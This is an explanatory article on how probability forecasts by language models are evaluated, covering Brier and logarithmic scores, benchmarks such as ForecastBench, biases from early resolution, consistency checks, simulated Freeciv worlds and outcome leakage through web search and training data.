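# How to verify probability forecasts by language models when few events resolve

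## What a probability forecast can be checked against

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 65% chance that a government falls before the summer. Forecast verification compares these probabilities with what happened to judge how good the forecasts are. Meteorologists have debated how to do this since the nineteenth century. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, now forecast elections, wars, prices and court rulings, and some of the people who build and test them think their forecasts are as good as the best human ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) makes this claim in its title. Superforecasters are people chosen for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026)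 instead reported a team of human professionals ahead of the models, though by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. To judge these claims, it helps to know what a probability can be checked against.

### Why one outcome is not enough

A single outcome can refute a probability forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. If a model gives an event an 80% chance and the event does not happen, the forecast may still be right, because an 80% forecast allows for one failure in five. The event's happening would not prove the forecast right either, since that outcome is also consistent with a forecast of 55%.

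Ideally, we would compare a forecast with the event's actual probability, but nobody ever observes that probability. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) say that each question gives "only a single draw" from the distribution the forecaster is trying to describe. An election, for example, is held only once, so we can't count how often the challenger would win if it were repeated.

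The standard practice is therefore to compare a set of probability forecasts with a record of which events occurred, according to the verification guide from the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists under the World Meteorological Organization. Of all the events to which a forecaster gave an 80% probability, about 80% should have occurred. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration.

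An early example comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, sorted 85 rain forecasts into five bands. Where the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time. In the band from 60% to 79% it rained 40% of the time. No single dry day could have shown that this forecaster was overstating the chance of rain, but the collection suggests it fairly clearly. (Only fairly: 85 forecasts in five bands is an average of 17 to a band, so each of those frequencies is rough.)

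Calibration alone is also not enough. About 29% of the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated by machine resolved Yes. That share is the base rate, the proportion of cases of a given kind in which the event happens. A forecaster who knew the base rate and answered 29% to every question would be almost perfectly calibrated, but useless to anyone who wanted to know which events to prepare for. Weather services call this kind of forecast climatology. It gives the long-run frequency of an event without using current conditions, and it is the usual standard that a real forecast has to beat.

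### Two scores

Evaluators want a number that gets better both when the probabilities are honest and when they separate the events that happen from those that do not. The most common one is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

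Here $p_i$ is the probability given for question $i$, $x_i$ is its outcome and $N$ is the number of questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if it does not. If four of five events forecast at 0.8 happen, the average score is $(4 \times 0.04 + 0.64)/5 = 0.16$. Answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, while the modern version runs from 0 to 1. Halving the scores in older papers that use his version makes them comparable with modern ones.

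The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Its values are zero or negative, and higher is better. With natural logarithms the two scores compare like this:

| Probability given to the event | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not happen |
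|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −∞ |

The scores differ most in the bottom two rows. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a wrong forecast is at most 1, so a wrong forecast of 100% scores only slightly worse than a wrong forecast of 99%. Under the logarithmic score, a wrong forecast of 100% receives an infinite penalty, which makes the average infinite however good the other forecasts are.

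### Why honesty pays under these scores, and not under others

In 1950, Brier worried that forecasters who knew how their office would grade them could issue the forecast that would get the best grade instead of the one they believed. He wanted a score that didn't reward this, and the squared error is one. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gives the two-line proof for AI forecasters.

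Say the forecaster believes that the event has probability $q$ but announces $p$. With probability $q$ the event happens and the score is $(1-p)^2$. With probability $1-q$ it does not, and the score is $p^2$. The expected score is

$$E = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster can't change the term $q(1-q)$, because it does not contain $p$. The term $(p-q)^2$ is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so the forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score only by announcing $q$. Someone who believes the probability is 0.8 expects a score of 0.16 from announcing 0.8, 0.17 from announcing 0.9, and 0.20 from announcing 1. Brier made the same point about forecasters who try to beat the system by announcing zeros and ones.

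A score is strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe. Gneiting and Raftery show that the logarithmic score is strictly proper.

The same formula shows why forecasts are so slow to check. Suppose $q$ is now the true chance of the event, and it is 0.7. One forecaster says 0.7 and another says 0.6. The better forecaster's expected score is 0.21 and the other's is 0.22. But on a single question, the better forecaster scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while the worse one scores 0.16 or 0.36. So the worse forecaster gets the better score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. The expected difference of 0.01 is tiny compared with the luck in each question, so it takes many questions for the luck to average out.

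Under this formula, a score also depends on how hard the questions are, so comparing scores from different tests can mislead. A perfect forecaster averages 0.25 on events that are truly 50% likely and 0.09 on events that are 90% likely. The second score is better only because the questions are easier.

Percentage correct, the measure most people try first, counts a forecast as right if the probability was on the correct side of 50%. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 therefore expects to score 80% whether they report 0.8, 0.51 or 0.99. Gneiting and Raftery class the measure as proper but not strictly proper, because no forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, but others can equal it. Percentage correct treats forecasts of 51% and 99% as the same, although they are very different to someone deciding whether to evacuate a town.

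The percentage of correct forecasts is also flawed because a forecaster can score well by always giving the more common answer. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research illustrates the measure with an invented year of daily rain forecasts, of which 304 out of 365, or 83%, were right. It was dry on 260 of those days, so a forecaster who said "no rain" every day would have been right 71% of the time. A forecaster who answered No to all the machine-generated questions of Bosse and colleagues would also have been right 71% of the time.

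A long run of trading profits is some evidence of good probabilities, since it is hard to keep making money with bad ones, but it doesn't show how good they were. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object that profit mixes accuracy with timing, bet size and appetite for risk. Reports of profit may also be selective. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, met a company founder who said that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Founders whose AIs lost money have less reason to mention their results.

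### How language models forecast, and where people test them

A developer asks a language model for a forecast by giving it the text of a question, the rules for deciding the outcome and the closing date. A model on its own answers from what it learned in training, but most serious systems also search for news. In Bosse and colleagues' system, a program built on a language model searched the web for evidence on each question, and a model then read the evidence and gave a probability. Developers often run the whole process several times and combine the answers. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), most winners of its tournaments for forecasting programs do this, then correct the combined figure for known biases and keep it away from 0% and 100%. A test therefore usually measures a whole system, and the same model can do better or worse depending on the other parts. *LLM-based Agents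 for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a range from a single unaided prompt to programs that choose their own searches and tools.

Probability forecasts can be tested live or on past events. A live test uses questions whose outcomes nobody knows when the forecasts are made, so it is slow because the evaluator has to wait for the answers. A backtest uses past events and is meant to limit the model to information available at the time. It can provide thousands of outcomes in an afternoon, but the test is valid only if the model had no access to those outcomes.

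The distinction between live forecasts and backtests can be unclear within a single study. Bosse and colleagues gathered their evidence live, in October 2025, for questions closing by the end of December. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out only towards the end of the year, so they gave it the evidence saved from October and told it that the month was still October. Some of the questions had probably resolved by then, which makes that model's result closer to a backtest.

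Much of the evidence about AI forecasters comes from two public live tests. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one of them, ForecastBench, which contains only questions whose answers are unknown at the time of forecasting (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025, *ForecastBench*). Some are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The rest are dataset questions, made by putting a data series into a template, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. In the original design, each dataset question had eight closing dates, from seven days to ten years ahead. For a human comparison, the institute also collected forecasts from superforecasters and the general public on 200 of the questions.

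ForecastBench opens a new round every two weeks. *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that since a relaunch each round has had 500 questions, half of each kind, which teams have one day to answer. Scoring starts after 14 days, and a system enters the ranking after 50 days. The paper describes two leaderboards, one for unmodified models and one for systems to which teams may add anything. Both use the Brier score, though Epoch AI notes that the leaderboard adjusts it for difficulty and then converts it to a scale on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

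FutureEval belongs to Metaculus, a website where people have been posting forecasts for over a decade. One part gives major models the same prompt on most of the site's open questions and ranks them by a score that Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* describes as based on logarithmic scores. In another part, outside developers enter their own programs, called bots, in tournaments for prize money. The main tournament runs three times a year, and Metaculus planned 300 to 500 questions for the summer 2026 edition. Each season, a hand-picked group called the Pro Forecasters answers a subset of the questions so that the bots can be compared with a human team.

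### Two meanings of "rarely resolve"

People who complain that important forecasting questions "rarely resolve" may have either of two problems in mind.

One problem is that few of the questions have an outcome yet. A ForecastBench question with a ten-year horizon, asked in 2026, resolves in 2036, when nobody will be using the model that answered it. Evaluators can solve this by waiting for outcomes or by asking about events in the next month.

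The other problem is that the event seldom happens. Karger and colleagues mention the question of whether a nuclear weapon would be detonated in 2023, which resolved on schedule on January 1, 2024. An evaluator could collect one such outcome every January for years without seeing a Yes. Over that time, a forecaster who always said 0.1% would have a Brier score of 0.000001, and one who always said 2% would have a score of 0.0004. Both scores look excellent, even though the second forecaster considers a detonation twenty times as likely as the first does. Waiting longer helps very little with this problem. Some questions have both problems, such as whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon in war in the next ten years.

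Weather forecasts are much easier to verify than language models' forecasts because a weather office issues the same kind of forecast every day at every station, and the rain gauge gives the outcome by the next morning. One station yields 365 resolved forecasts a year, and a hundred stations yield 36,500. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research recommends pooling results over time and place in this way, but cautions that a pool of unlike cases can hide where the forecasts are bad. Questions for language models differ from one another almost by design, and may concern a court case, a hurricane or a vote in parliament. Someone also has to write each question and later find out what happened. When Bosse and colleagues had an expert carefully determine the outcomes, it took 13 minutes per question.

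The evaluator of an AI forecaster therefore faces four difficulties: few outcomes, rare events, correlation and leakage. Weather offices know the first three well. They have short records for new forecasts, they must forecast rare events such as tornadoes, and neighbouring stations often get rain at the same time, much as the 121 questions about Gaza war diplomacy in the set of 1,499 could depend on the same piece of news. Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster in a backtest. It is a much larger worry with language models because the internet text they are trained on may include the outcome.

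## Choosing questions and handling those that have not resolved

Even when outcomes are scarce, using each one as soon as it arrives is a mistake for many questions, because a Yes can arrive at any time but a No only at the deadline. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives a sample question from ForecastBench's round of September 28, 2025, about whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. A landing would resolve the question that day, but if nobody lands, it stays open until the deadline.

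### The earliest outcomes are a biased sample

Suppose that 100 questions each ask whether some event will happen within ten years, and that each event has a true chance of 30%. If the risk is steady, it comes to about 3.5% a year. After one year, three or four of the events have happened and their questions have resolved Yes. No question has resolved No, and none can for another nine years. Now take a forecaster who said 30% every time, which is correct, and another who said 90%, and average their Brier scores over the questions that have resolved so far:

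| Time since the forecast | Resolved questions | Brier score, said 30% | Brier score, said 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 or 4, all Yes | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 9 years | about 27, all Yes | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 10 years | 100, of which 30 Yes | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The forecaster who said 90% leads until the deadline. Adding questions makes this worse. With 10,000 questions, about 350 would have resolved after a year, all Yes, and the wrong forecaster's lead would look conclusive. Some questions have the opposite bias. For example, a question about whether a president will stay in office until 2030 can only resolve early as No.

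The bias goes away if the evaluator decides which forecasts to score without looking at what happened. One way is to score only the questions whose deadlines have passed, even if others have already resolved. In the example, this sets aside three or four known outcomes after the first year and yields no score for ten years.

So it helps to ask the same questions with shorter deadlines as well. If the 100 questions are also posed with a one-year deadline, all of those versions resolve after a year, 96 or 97 of them No. A forecaster who believes the ten-year risk is 30%, spread evenly over time, should answer about 3.5%, and one who believes it is 90% should answer about 21%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.034 and 0.063, so the more accurate forecaster gets the lower, better score. ForecastBench's dataset questions work this way, with eight fixed closing dates, but its market questions have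 whatever deadline the platform's users chose.

### When resolving gives the answer away

The same fault appears in backtests, where it can also reveal the answer to the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this logical leakage and explains it with a time traveller. If someone from 2035 asks you whether humans will find alien life before 2040, and says they will mark your answer immediately, the answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know that it was no.

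Their more realistic example is a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026. A backtest run in 2025 could include the question only because her death had already resolved it, so a model that knew the test date could infer the answer without knowing anything about her health.

Published question sets contain such cases. Halawi and colleagues collected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, but kept those with later deadlines, such as one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Paleka, Goel and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of that set needed no forecasting for this reason. In a set by Tao and colleagues, the share was at least 10%.

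Even those small shares could matter, because the differences that evaluators are trying to measure are also small. If a model gets a perfect score on a tenth of the questions, an average Brier score of 0.20 falls to 0.18. The gap between the best language model and superforecasters on ForecastBench in autumn 2025 was also 0.02. As Paleka, Goel and colleagues concede, nobody has shown that models exploited these questions, and a flaw that helps every model equally would not change the models' ranking. But comparing the models with humans who forecast at the time, without that clue, would still be unfair.

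The remedy is to keep a question only if the evaluator could have verified every possible outcome by the evaluation date. This excludes many questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), a study described below, used questions from two forecasting platforms only if they were due to resolve, and did resolve, between May 1 and August 15, 2024. That left just over 500 questions, and 242 after a quality check.

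### Questions written after the event

Since suitable old questions are scarce, some researchers have a language model read past news articles and write questions that someone could have asked beforehand. But nobody would have asked many of them. One question in a set by Dai and colleagues asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. It's hard to see why anyone would write this unless a body had turned up there. Paleka, Goel and colleagues subjectively judge that over 90% of the set is too specific in this way.

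They also tried to measure how much a question's wording reveals about its answer. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021 that could not have known any of the outcomes, on the earlier questions in the set and tested it on the later ones, without any news. It got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, where guessing would get 50%. On questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold, it got only 55% and 59% right. It was almost certainly recognizing wording typical of questions whose answer is Yes, not forecasting.

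Such sets also lack some questions. If a company closed early in 2025, few journalists wrote about it afterwards, so a model that writes questions from news articles is unlikely to ask about its revenue later that year, even though the question was sensible in 2024 and the answer was zero.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues partly fixed this by altering names and details in the questions to make similar ones with the opposite outcome. This reduced the excess of Yes answers, but the questions remained oddly specific. Writing the questions before the events, as Bosse and colleagues did, avoids the problem altogether but requires waiting for the outcomes.

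### What is in the question pools

Even fairly chosen questions cover only what somebody found easy to ask. Paleka, Goel and colleagues reprint a table of 6,402 questions from ForecastBench's question bank, of which 3,220 came from ACLED, a database of armed conflicts and protests. These all follow one of two templates, asking whether a country will have more events of some type, such as riots, in a 30-day period than its recent average, or more than ten times as many. Questions from the other databases are just as uniform, asking whether a share price will be higher on a given date or whether it will be warmer at a French weather station.

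Karger and colleagues draw equal numbers of questions from each source, so this imbalance does not carry over directly to the test. Each round has 250 dataset questions from five databases, so about 50 of the 500 ordinary questions should concern conflict, rather than half. Still, half of the final score comes from templated questions, which are mostly about whether a number will go up. A simple statistical model can do well on those without taking politics into account.

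The other half depends on the tastes of people who use prediction platforms. Of the 914 Polymarket questions in the table, 468 were about sports. Manifold lets its users ask anything, including whether they will go to the gym today. Evaluators usually filter out such questions by requiring a minimum number of forecasters, but this also removes many reasonable questions, especially ones that resolve too quickly to attract enough forecasters.

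A good score on ForecastBench is therefore evidence of skill on databases like these and on the kinds of events people bet on, but it doesn't show how far that skill extends. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that the best human and AI forecasters keep getting AI progress wrong. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI solved one. One miss at 5% proves little, but Alexander has stronger evidence in that the errors have gone in the same direction every year. Some experts deny that there is anything to explain.

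An evaluator can at least report scores separately for each topic and time horizon, so that a reader interested in wars does not have to rely on an average that includes football. Each score is then based on fewer outcomes.

### Scoring open questions against the crowd

If the outcome is years away, an evaluator might score the forecast against something available now. ForecastBench's original design did this for market questions. Until a question resolved, Karger and colleagues scored the model by the squared difference between its forecast and the platform's crowd forecast from the previous day. They reasoned that crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the deadline approaches.

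This method corrects the bias in the ten-year example. After one year, each event that has not yet happened still has a 27% chance of happening in the remaining nine. If the crowd knows this, the forecaster who said 30% scores about 0.001 on each open question, and the one who said 90% scores about 0.39. The method also removes the noise of a single outcome. If the crowd has the true chance exactly right, the score depends only on how far the forecast is from that chance.

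But the crowd may be wrong. Say it puts an event at 40% and the true chance is 60%. A model that correctly says 60% scores 0.04 against the crowd, while a model that says 40% scores a perfect 0. Once the question resolves, their expected scores are 0.24 and 0.28, in the opposite order. Crowd scoring can show that a model is much worse than the crowd. It can't show that a model is better, except where the crowd later comes round to the model's view. (The later crowd forecast is the one that counts, so a model does get credit for seeing where opinion is heading.)

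A model can also easily score well by finding the market price and repeating it, as some models have done. Paleka, Goel and colleagues suggest giving every forecaster the price and measuring only how much they improve on it. This is a better test of a model that is supposed to beat the market, but it too can only be scored once the events resolve.

Averaging open and resolved questions together also makes a model's score depend on how many have resolved. A model that forecasts 50% on a fair coin toss scores 0 while the question is open, if the crowd also forecasts 50%, and 0.25 once it resolves. Its average therefore gets worse as questions resolve, even if its forecasts are perfect. Two models' averages are comparable only if they cover the same questions, scored on the same day.

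### Logical consistency

Some errors can be detected before the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues test ten conditions of this kind and measure each violation by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from it.

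Their example of 50% and 60% works as follows. Treat the two forecasts as prices offered by a market maker, who adjusts a price as people trade and pays by the logarithmic score: someone who moves the price of an event from $a$ to $p$ receives $\log p - \log a$ if the event happens, and $\log(1-p) - \log(1-a)$ if it does not. The trader moves the two inconsistent prices to a consistent pair, $p$ and $1-p$. The total profit is then

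$$\log\frac{p^2}{0.5 \times 0.4} \ \text{ if the candidate wins,} \qquad \log\frac{(1-p)^2}{0.5 \times 0.6} \ \text{ if not.}$$

The two are equal at $p \approx 0.45$, where the trader gains about 0.01 whoever wins. The researchers count a check as failed when the guaranteed gain is 0.01 or more. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the check on opposites for 58% of the questions from forecasting platforms.

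To test whether consistency was related to accuracy, they compared the forecasters' violations with their Brier scores on questions that had resolved. The best indicator was a check that the chance of $P$, times the chance of $Q$ if $P$ happens, equals the chance of both. Across the forecasters, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on platform questions and 0.71 on questions written from news. (A positive correlation here means that the more consistent forecasters were more accurate.) Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had weaker correlations with the Brier score, 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions. Violations of the check on opposites had a correlation of 0.60 on platform questions but −0.36 on news questions, where the more consistent forecasters were less accurate.

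The 0.92 may be too high, because it is the highest of 40 correlations (from ten checks, two sets of questions and two ways of measuring violations) and rests on a handful of forecasters built from eight models. But this check gave at least 0.69 in all four combinations of question set and measure. Part of the correlation must come from differences in the models' general ability.

Consistency is also much easier to fake than accuracy. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. When Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them consistent on particular checks, the forecasts improved on those checks but did not reliably become more accurate.

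Later tests have given mixed results on how consistent models now are. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of forecasts on prediction markets, found that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested events reliably. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found many inconsistencies in a system built on GPT-5.1 that searches the web. The system answered each question separately, so it could use different articles for related questions, which may explain some of the difference between the two results.

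Yuan, Alur and colleagues also tried several ways to remove the contradictions, and scored the results on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Another method, which used a language model without special training, also removed every violation but made the score 4.0% worse. Averaging ten runs of the original system improved the score by 6.6% but left about half of the inconsistency. Their own method produced the largest improvement, 9.3%, and removed most of the violations, but it used a model they had trained on real outcomes.

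Consistency checks can show today that a forecaster is bad, even on questions about 2050, but passing them is weak evidence that a forecaster is good. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues have published 3,000 checks built from questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Once those questions resolve, researchers can test whether consistency in 2024 predicted accuracy over the following four years.

### Short horizons as a guide to long ones

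Another substitute is to test forecasts for the next few weeks and assume that the forecasters who do best on these are also the best over several years. Most rankings implicitly rely on this assumption because few longer-range forecasts have resolved. ForecastBench's comparison with superforecasters began in July 2024, so its three-year forecasts come due in July 2027 and its ten-year forecasts in 2034.

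Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found cases in which the assumption fails badly. They gave language models the first 12 weeks of measles counts from an epidemic season in a US state and asked for forecasts up to 20 weeks ahead. They used 1,339 such series from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine. The models gave five percentiles for the number of cases instead of a single probability, and the researchers scored these forecasts with a measure that in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold.

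More capable models forecast the epidemic better two weeks ahead but tended to forecast it worse twenty weeks ahead. The rank correlation between general capability and forecast quality fell from 0.64 to −0.41. The more capable models had detected the exponential growth and extended it, so their 90th percentile was far too high once the epidemic peaked and declined. The correlation also reversed in a strategy game, from 0.67 at the shortest horizon to −0.42 at the longest. More capable models also made worse long-range forecasts of COVID-19 cases, house prices and hyperinflation, though the researchers had picked those series because the trend broke.

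This result has limits. The reversal occurs only when growth is faster than linear and then stops. In artificial series with linear growth and a crash, better models did better, and influenza showed no reversal. The models mostly saw numbers without labels, and the researchers had set reasoning to a minimum. Telling the models that the measles figures concerned a communicable disease weakened the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08, among those with enough valid answers. But knowledge did not always help. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, noted that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation, but it still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

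The problem did not show up on yes-or-no questions. In the strategy game, the models that did worse at the long horizon on the percentile score did better on the Brier score. The Brier score is capped at 1, so if two forecasters are sure that prices will pass a threshold and prices don't, the one who expected a millionfold rise scores no worse than the one who expected prices to double. Short-horizon results on yes-or-no questions are good evidence about other short-horizon yes-or-no questions, but the ranking may be reversed for long-range forecasts of anything that grows.

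### Worlds that can run again

A simulated world can produce outcomes on demand, and no news article has reported them. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game similar to *Civilization*, in which several computer-controlled civilisations found cities, trade and fight. It stops a game at turn 60, gives the forecaster a written report on it, and asks what will be true at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. The game then continues so that the forecasts can be checked. The study produced 4,655 yes-or-no questions from 11 worlds.

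The models made almost no errors on questions about turn 60 itself, so they could read the reports, but they had more trouble forecasting. Nine selected models had average Brier scores from 0.220 to 0.313, while a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25. In a small pilot, ten people answered 24 questions that asked for a range of values, and their combined forecast did no better than spreading the probability evenly.

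Across 30 models, Brier scores in the game had a rank correlation of 0.43 with Brier scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions, which are about real-world events. The correlation was 0.63 at the shortest horizon, fell to 0.17 at the fifth, and rose somewhat at longer horizons. General capability had a correlation of 0.48 with the game scores, so the game may measure a model's overall ability as much as its forecasting skill.

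*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer agreement, using a larger test built from 475 Freeciv worlds. Its combined score had correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 with live forecasting leaderboards, but each comparison covered only four to six models. With six models, a correlation of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.98, which includes zero. Pooling the comparisons gave a correlation of 0.73, which is unlikely to be chance. But the combined score also had a correlation of 0.76 with a general capability index, so the agreement may reflect general capability rather than forecasting skill in particular.

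In a simulation, unlike a live test, an evaluator can restart the same world hundreds of times with different random numbers and count how often an event happens. That frequency is very close to the event's true probability. Lee, Merrill and Karger propose scoring forecasts against it, though they haven't done so yet. Li, Yu and colleagues already use repeated runs to estimate how well a perfect forecaster could do, which separates a model's mistakes from bad luck.

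### Conditional questions

Many of the forecasts that people most want are conditional, such as how likely a recession is if a government raises tariffs. These are especially hard to check because the question has no answer if the condition is not met, and a prediction market has to refund the bets. Out of a hundred such questions, each with a 10% chance that its condition is met, about ten can be scored.

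ForecastBench partly avoids this with its combination questions, which ask for the probability of each of the four possible outcomes of two events. These questions always resolve, and dividing the probability of both events by the probability of the first gives the forecast for the second conditional on the first. The 2024 language models in the first round did badly on them. On a set that included such questions, the best model had a Brier score of 0.130, against 0.076 for superforecasters, even though Karger and colleagues had calculated the humans' combined forecasts by treating the two events as independent. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that models still did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

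Even a correct conditional forecast may not tell a government what to do. Alexander gives the example of a forecast that the economy will probably be bad if the Democrats win the next election. This could be because voters turn to the Democrats when the economy is already bad, rather than because Democrats harm it. Finding out would require running the same election twice with different winners. An evaluator can make this kind of comparison in Freeciv by loading a saved game, changing one thing and playing on.

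In two pilots, Lee, Merrill and Karger gave a civilisation a new form of government or 500 extra gold. All nine models they tested forecast better on average when told about the change. Li, Yu and colleagues tried 11 kinds of change and asked models to predict the direction and size of the effect. Most models predicted the direction better than chance. Nearly all predicted the size less accurately than a forecaster who assumed no effect, and they revised their forecasts about as much after placebo changes, which should have made little difference, as after real ones. Skill at ordinary forecasts did not reliably carry over to predicting effects. GLM-5.3 was the best of the 11 models at forecasting quantities, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was well behind it on that task, was better at predicting whether a change would raise or lower them.

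Freeciv's civilisations follow fixed rules, and real governments react to one another in ways that the game does not capture. Alexander argues for using it anyway because performance may drop similarly in both settings from ordinary to conditional to causal questions, even if the real world is harder throughout. The Forecasting Research Institute is preparing a new test of conditional forecasts, which may show whether performance still drops between ordinary and conditional questions.

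## Keeping the outcomes out of the test

Evaluators test forecasters on past events, even though anyone can look up the outcomes, because live tests are too slow for much of their work. A developer who changes how a forecaster searches for news wants to know this week whether the change helped. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, built a backtest of 287 questions as they stood on July 1, 2026. The median question ran for 62 days, so a live test would have needed two months to score half of them. Because the outcomes were already known, the researchers could test eight models on the same questions under four search conditions. Each live round uses new questions, which makes it harder to compare this month's model with last month's.

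*Backtesting with LLMs*, an article by the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, explains why nobody tests human traders on past events. A person can't forget how the Brexit vote went and then say what they would have predicted. Language models can't forget the outcomes they know either, and a model that searches the web can also look up the ones it doesn't know.

### Search results from after the forecast date

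Google and DuckDuckGo both let users limit a search to pages from before a given date, and many published backtests have relied on this filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested how well it works. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They then collected about 100 pages per question from each search engine, with the date filter set to the day the question opened. They gave gpt-oss-120b every page along with the question and its answer, and had it grade how much the page revealed about the answer.

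| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any information from after the date | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page giving a major clue | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

The second and third rows count a question even if only one page in a hundred revealed its outcome, so a forecaster that reads just the top few results would see such pages less often. The model's grades are also imperfect, and matched 76% of the time when two people graded 134 of the pages, though most disagreements were small.

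Some pages leaked outcomes because their owners had later edited them. One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, and the filter let through a 2017 missile database that now listed launches up to 2023. The text of a 2016 article leaked nothing, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the date on the page doesn't solve this, since one page marked as last updated in 2020 also mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also leak an outcome by omission. For example, a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 and mentions no war answers the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

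El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its knowledge cutoff. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, hardly better than the 0.244 it got with no pages, and 0.108 with only pages that gave a major clue or the answer. The typical backtest is probably less inflated, because they chose questions that each had at least one page revealing the answer, and a real search returns both clean and leaky pages. If leaky pages improved a model's score by the same amount on the 41% of questions where Google returned the answer, and by nothing on the rest, its average score would improve by about 0.055. That is still more than twice the gap between the best model and superforecasters on ForecastBench in autumn 2025.

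Search results can also leak outcomes when every page is old, because the search engine may rank those pages using newer information. Paleka, Goel and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, although the date had no strong link with politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. The researchers strongly suspect, but can't prove, that later events shaped these rankings. Checking each page separately can't detect this kind of leak.

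### What the model remembers

Even without access to search, a model may still remember outcomes from its training data. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave a language model transcripts of company earnings calls from autumn 2019 and asked it to predict each firm's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. Telling the model not to use later information did not eliminate the leaks. Removing company names did not reliably prevent them either, because the model could identify the firm from the remaining text 70% of the time.

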